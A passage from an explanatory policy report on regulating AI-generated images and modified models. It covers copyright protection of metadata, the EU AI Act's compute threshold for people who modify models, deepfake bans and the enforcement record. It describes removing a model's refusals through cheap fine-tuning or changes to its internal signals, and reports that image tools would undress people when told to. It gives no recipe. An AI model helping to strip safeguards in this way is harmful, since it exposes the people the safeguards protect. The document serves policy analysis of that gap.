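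Because of the word "maliciously", someone who crops a picture or clears its metadata to hide a home address shouldn't be liable. The authorities therefore have to judge a person's purpose, and a broad reading of the word could threaten people who remove identifying data from politically sensitive footage. The measures set no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws.

In the United States, the nearest general rule is Section 1202 of the copyright statute, which protects "copyright management information", such as a photographer's name or the terms for using a picture. Someone who intentionally removes this information can owe between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation, but only if they know, or have good reason to know, that the removal will help somebody infringe copyright or hide an infringement.

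Many claims fail because of this second condition. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued a company whose software stripped metadata from their pictures of houses. A federal appeals court ruled against them because they couldn't show that the company knew the removal would lead to infringement. A social network that routinely deletes metadata could use the same defence.

Copyright law fits AI marks even less well. A watermark that shows only that AI made a picture doesn't obviously identify an author or owner. US courts have held that a work made entirely by AI has no copyright, so there may be nothing to infringe. Section 1202 also doesn't ban supplying removal tools. It could still help a news photographer if somebody deletes their signed credit and then sells the picture, but it is a poor way to stop people from passing off AI images as real.

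### People who modify models

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The original developer is a provider. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes one too. The main test is whether the modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 10²⁴. Someone then removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it with 10¹⁹ operations:

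10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁵

The change falls short of the threshold by a factor of 100,000, even on a generous estimate of 10¹⁹ operations. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token of text. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens, which took roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. They were trying to restore missing biology knowledge, and removing refusals usually takes far less compute. Some methods change only the model's internal signals and need no training.

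If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines use a third of a fixed amount instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, still about 3,300 times as many as the fine-tuning in the example.

The Commission had a good reason to set the threshold high, since a clinic that fine-tunes a model to write medical notes shouldn't have to produce the same paperwork as an AI developer. The amount of computing used is also a fair guide to how much a modification could add to a model's abilities, but it is a very poor way to tell whether the modification has removed a safeguard.

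A lower threshold would not solve the problem by itself. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. These duties do not require them to preserve the model's refusals, and providers of open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation. A person who crossed the threshold could publish a summary of the harmful examples used for fine-tuning and still distribute the fine-tuned model.

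Several other provisions apply regardless of how much computing a modification takes, but each covers only some cases:

| Provision | When it applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the AI Act | The modifier offers an AI system that generates content | The output needs a mark, but the system doesn't have to refuse anything |
| High-risk rules in the AI Act | The modifier substantially changes a high-risk system or gives a system a high-risk purpose | Most chatbots and image generators. The duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
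| Rules for models with systemic risk | The original developer used more than 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission designates the model | The model in the example. Modifiers below the threshold have no such duties |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | The altered system makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | Hacking, weapons and other harms |
| Criminal law | Somebody commits or knowingly assists a crime | Publishing an altered model with no provable link to a crime |

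The rules on systemic risk may help the most, because they apply before release. The developer of a very large model has to assess and reduce serious risks, and a thorough assessment of an open-weight model should include what happens after somebody removes its refusals. The rules in the table leave a large gap for smaller models and for anyone who alters a model after release. For example, a person in the EU can fine-tune a text model to answer every question about hacking and upload it under a plain description. Unless prosecutors can connect that person to a particular attack, it is hard to find a rule that the upload breaks.

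### Bans on sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers have gone furthest on sexual images, where the evidence of harm is also clearest. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that a ban took effect on 2 December. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than double the maximum for unmarked output.

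The ban goes beyond apps advertised for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, and gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. This could affect many general image generators. In July, a European watchdog found that seven of the nine leading image tools it tested on Hugging Face would undress a woman when given a plain instruction (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

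For open-weight models, the dispute will be over what counts as "adequate" safeguards. Black Forest Labs, for instance, has results from testing FLUX.2 against abusive prompts but none from testing it against fine-tuning. If adequate safeguards have to survive modification, hardly any open-weight image model could be shown to comply. If resisting abusive prompts is enough, a developer can comply with safeguards that other people will later remove, and those people become responsible. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A workable compromise would require developers to filter the training data and test resistance to easy, well-known forms of tampering, without requiring them to make tampering impossible.

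It is also unclear whether the ban covers sites that host models other people upload, since it applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. But under the Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal material and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability. A specific complaint about an altered model may therefore be more effective than the ban alone.

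The AI Act doesn't impose its duties on purely personal use, so private individuals are mostly governed by criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and publish them without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. British law goes further by making it an offence to create one of an adult, even if nobody shares it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such images, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

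These laws apply however the offender made the image, so prosecutors need not identify the original model, find a watermark or prove that anyone removed a safeguard. This makes the laws more durable than any rule about a particular technique, but they usually apply only after the victim has been harmed.

### Enforcement so far

The newest rules have almost no enforcement record. By 5 December 2026, the EU's nudification ban had applied for three days, and California's duties for platforms and hosts had not begun. Powers to enforce much of the AI Act took effect on 2 August, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026). The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SB 1000 ended any earlier Californian lawsuit over conduct that the amended law allows.

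Authorities have used older laws in the meantime. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's law on unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. In June 2025 the city attorney's office announced that ten of them were offline or no longer available in California, and that one company had agreed to pay $100,000. This is a success, but it took ten months, and sites that are unavailable in California may still be accessible elsewhere.

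In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. China has acted on the largest scale. In February its internet regulator announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed more than 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the regulator can make platforms act, but not how much unlabelled content remained or how many of the decisions were right.

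How well a law works depends heavily on whether the offender has something to lose. OpenAI and Google have offices, customers and revenue in Europe, so a fine of 3% of turnover is a credible threat. Z.ai is harder to reach, but regulators can more easily reach European businesses that build products with its models, and those businesses must mark their own output.

A foreign nudification site has fewer ties to Europe. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that such a site needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait from a user, and that the first few pictures are free. The operator can ignore a letter from a European regulator, and a fine may be impossible to collect. But the site still needs to take payments, rent servers and appear in search results, so authorities can pressure the companies that provide these services. This will not stop a determined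 operator from returning under another name, but it can make the business less profitable.

An anonymous person who uploads an altered model for free earns no income from it that could be cut off. The host can remove the model and close the account, and lineage inference can show which model it was derived from, but none of these steps identifies the uploader. Someone who downloads the model and uses it only on a private computer is even harder to act against, because companies and regulators have no reason to notice until an image or an attack appears.
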